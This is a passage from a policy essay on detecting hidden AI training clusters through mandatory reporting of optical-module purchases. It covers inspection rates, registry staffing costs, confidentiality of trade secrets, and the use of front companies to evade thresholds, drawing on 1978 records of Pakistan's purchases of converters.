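Inspectors would make about five visits a year, and roughly three in four would find nothing wrong. Those fruitless visits would be worth making to find a hidden cluster, provided that governments treat a visit as a routine check. Being selected for a visit would be a poor basis for sanctions, let alone war. Adding some randomly chosen visits would make being inspected less embarrassing.

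The system would also miss about a third of the hidden clusters under these assumptions, and a capable state could hide a larger share. If such a state prepared its paperwork so well that the first comparison flagged only 20% of its purchases, inspectors would find about one hidden cluster every three years, and 93% of their visits would be to honest owners. Lowering the reporting threshold would also add honest cases. With 20,000 reports and the original error rates, inspectors would need about 21 visits a year to find the same 1.3 clusters.

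### Objections

Suppose the registry spends one working day on each report, two more on each set of written questions, 20 on each outside check and 100 on each inspection. The 4,000 reports and their follow-up would then take about 5,400 working days a year, or 25 full-time staff. At $200,000 per person, the staff would cost $5 million a year, the price of 10,000 ordinary 800G modules. Companies would complain about their own costs, but large suppliers already record most of this information for warranties.

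In 1978 Emerson objected to losing business, warning of unemployment and damages if it had to cancel, and argued that an ordinary electronics firm could copy the converters anyway (summarised in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023)). According to a British letter from the same year, refusing to sell might only delay Pakistan, because several countries made converters (*Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023)). These arguments are much weaker against a duty to report, since the seller can still complete the sale. But secretive buyers would go to any major producing country that stayed out of the agreement.

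Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Reports of orders and delivery dates would reveal how fast each AI company was expanding, and a rival government might see them. For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend technology that protects confidential information. For example, the seller and buyer could use a shared secret key to convert each serial number into a code, and the registry could compare the codes without seeing the numbers. The key is necessary because serial numbers follow patterns that an outsider could guess. Inspectors would still eventually need an address, so the registry would have to limit who sees it.

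A buyer could also split a purchase into small orders. Pakistan did this with its converters, and the British government recognized the "piecemeal" buying as part of a single project, according to the State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978). A buyer who wanted 300,000 800G modules within a year would need 61 front companies to keep each company below the threshold. With so many companies, the registry would have a good chance of finding shared addresses, owners or bank accounts.

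This reply is much less convincing for small clusters. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 10,000 modules of 800G, which three front companies could buy without any of them reaching the threshold. A state could repeat this at many sites and train across them over slow links. A threshold low enough to catch such purchases would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses, so whoever tracks the chips would have to find most clusters of this size.
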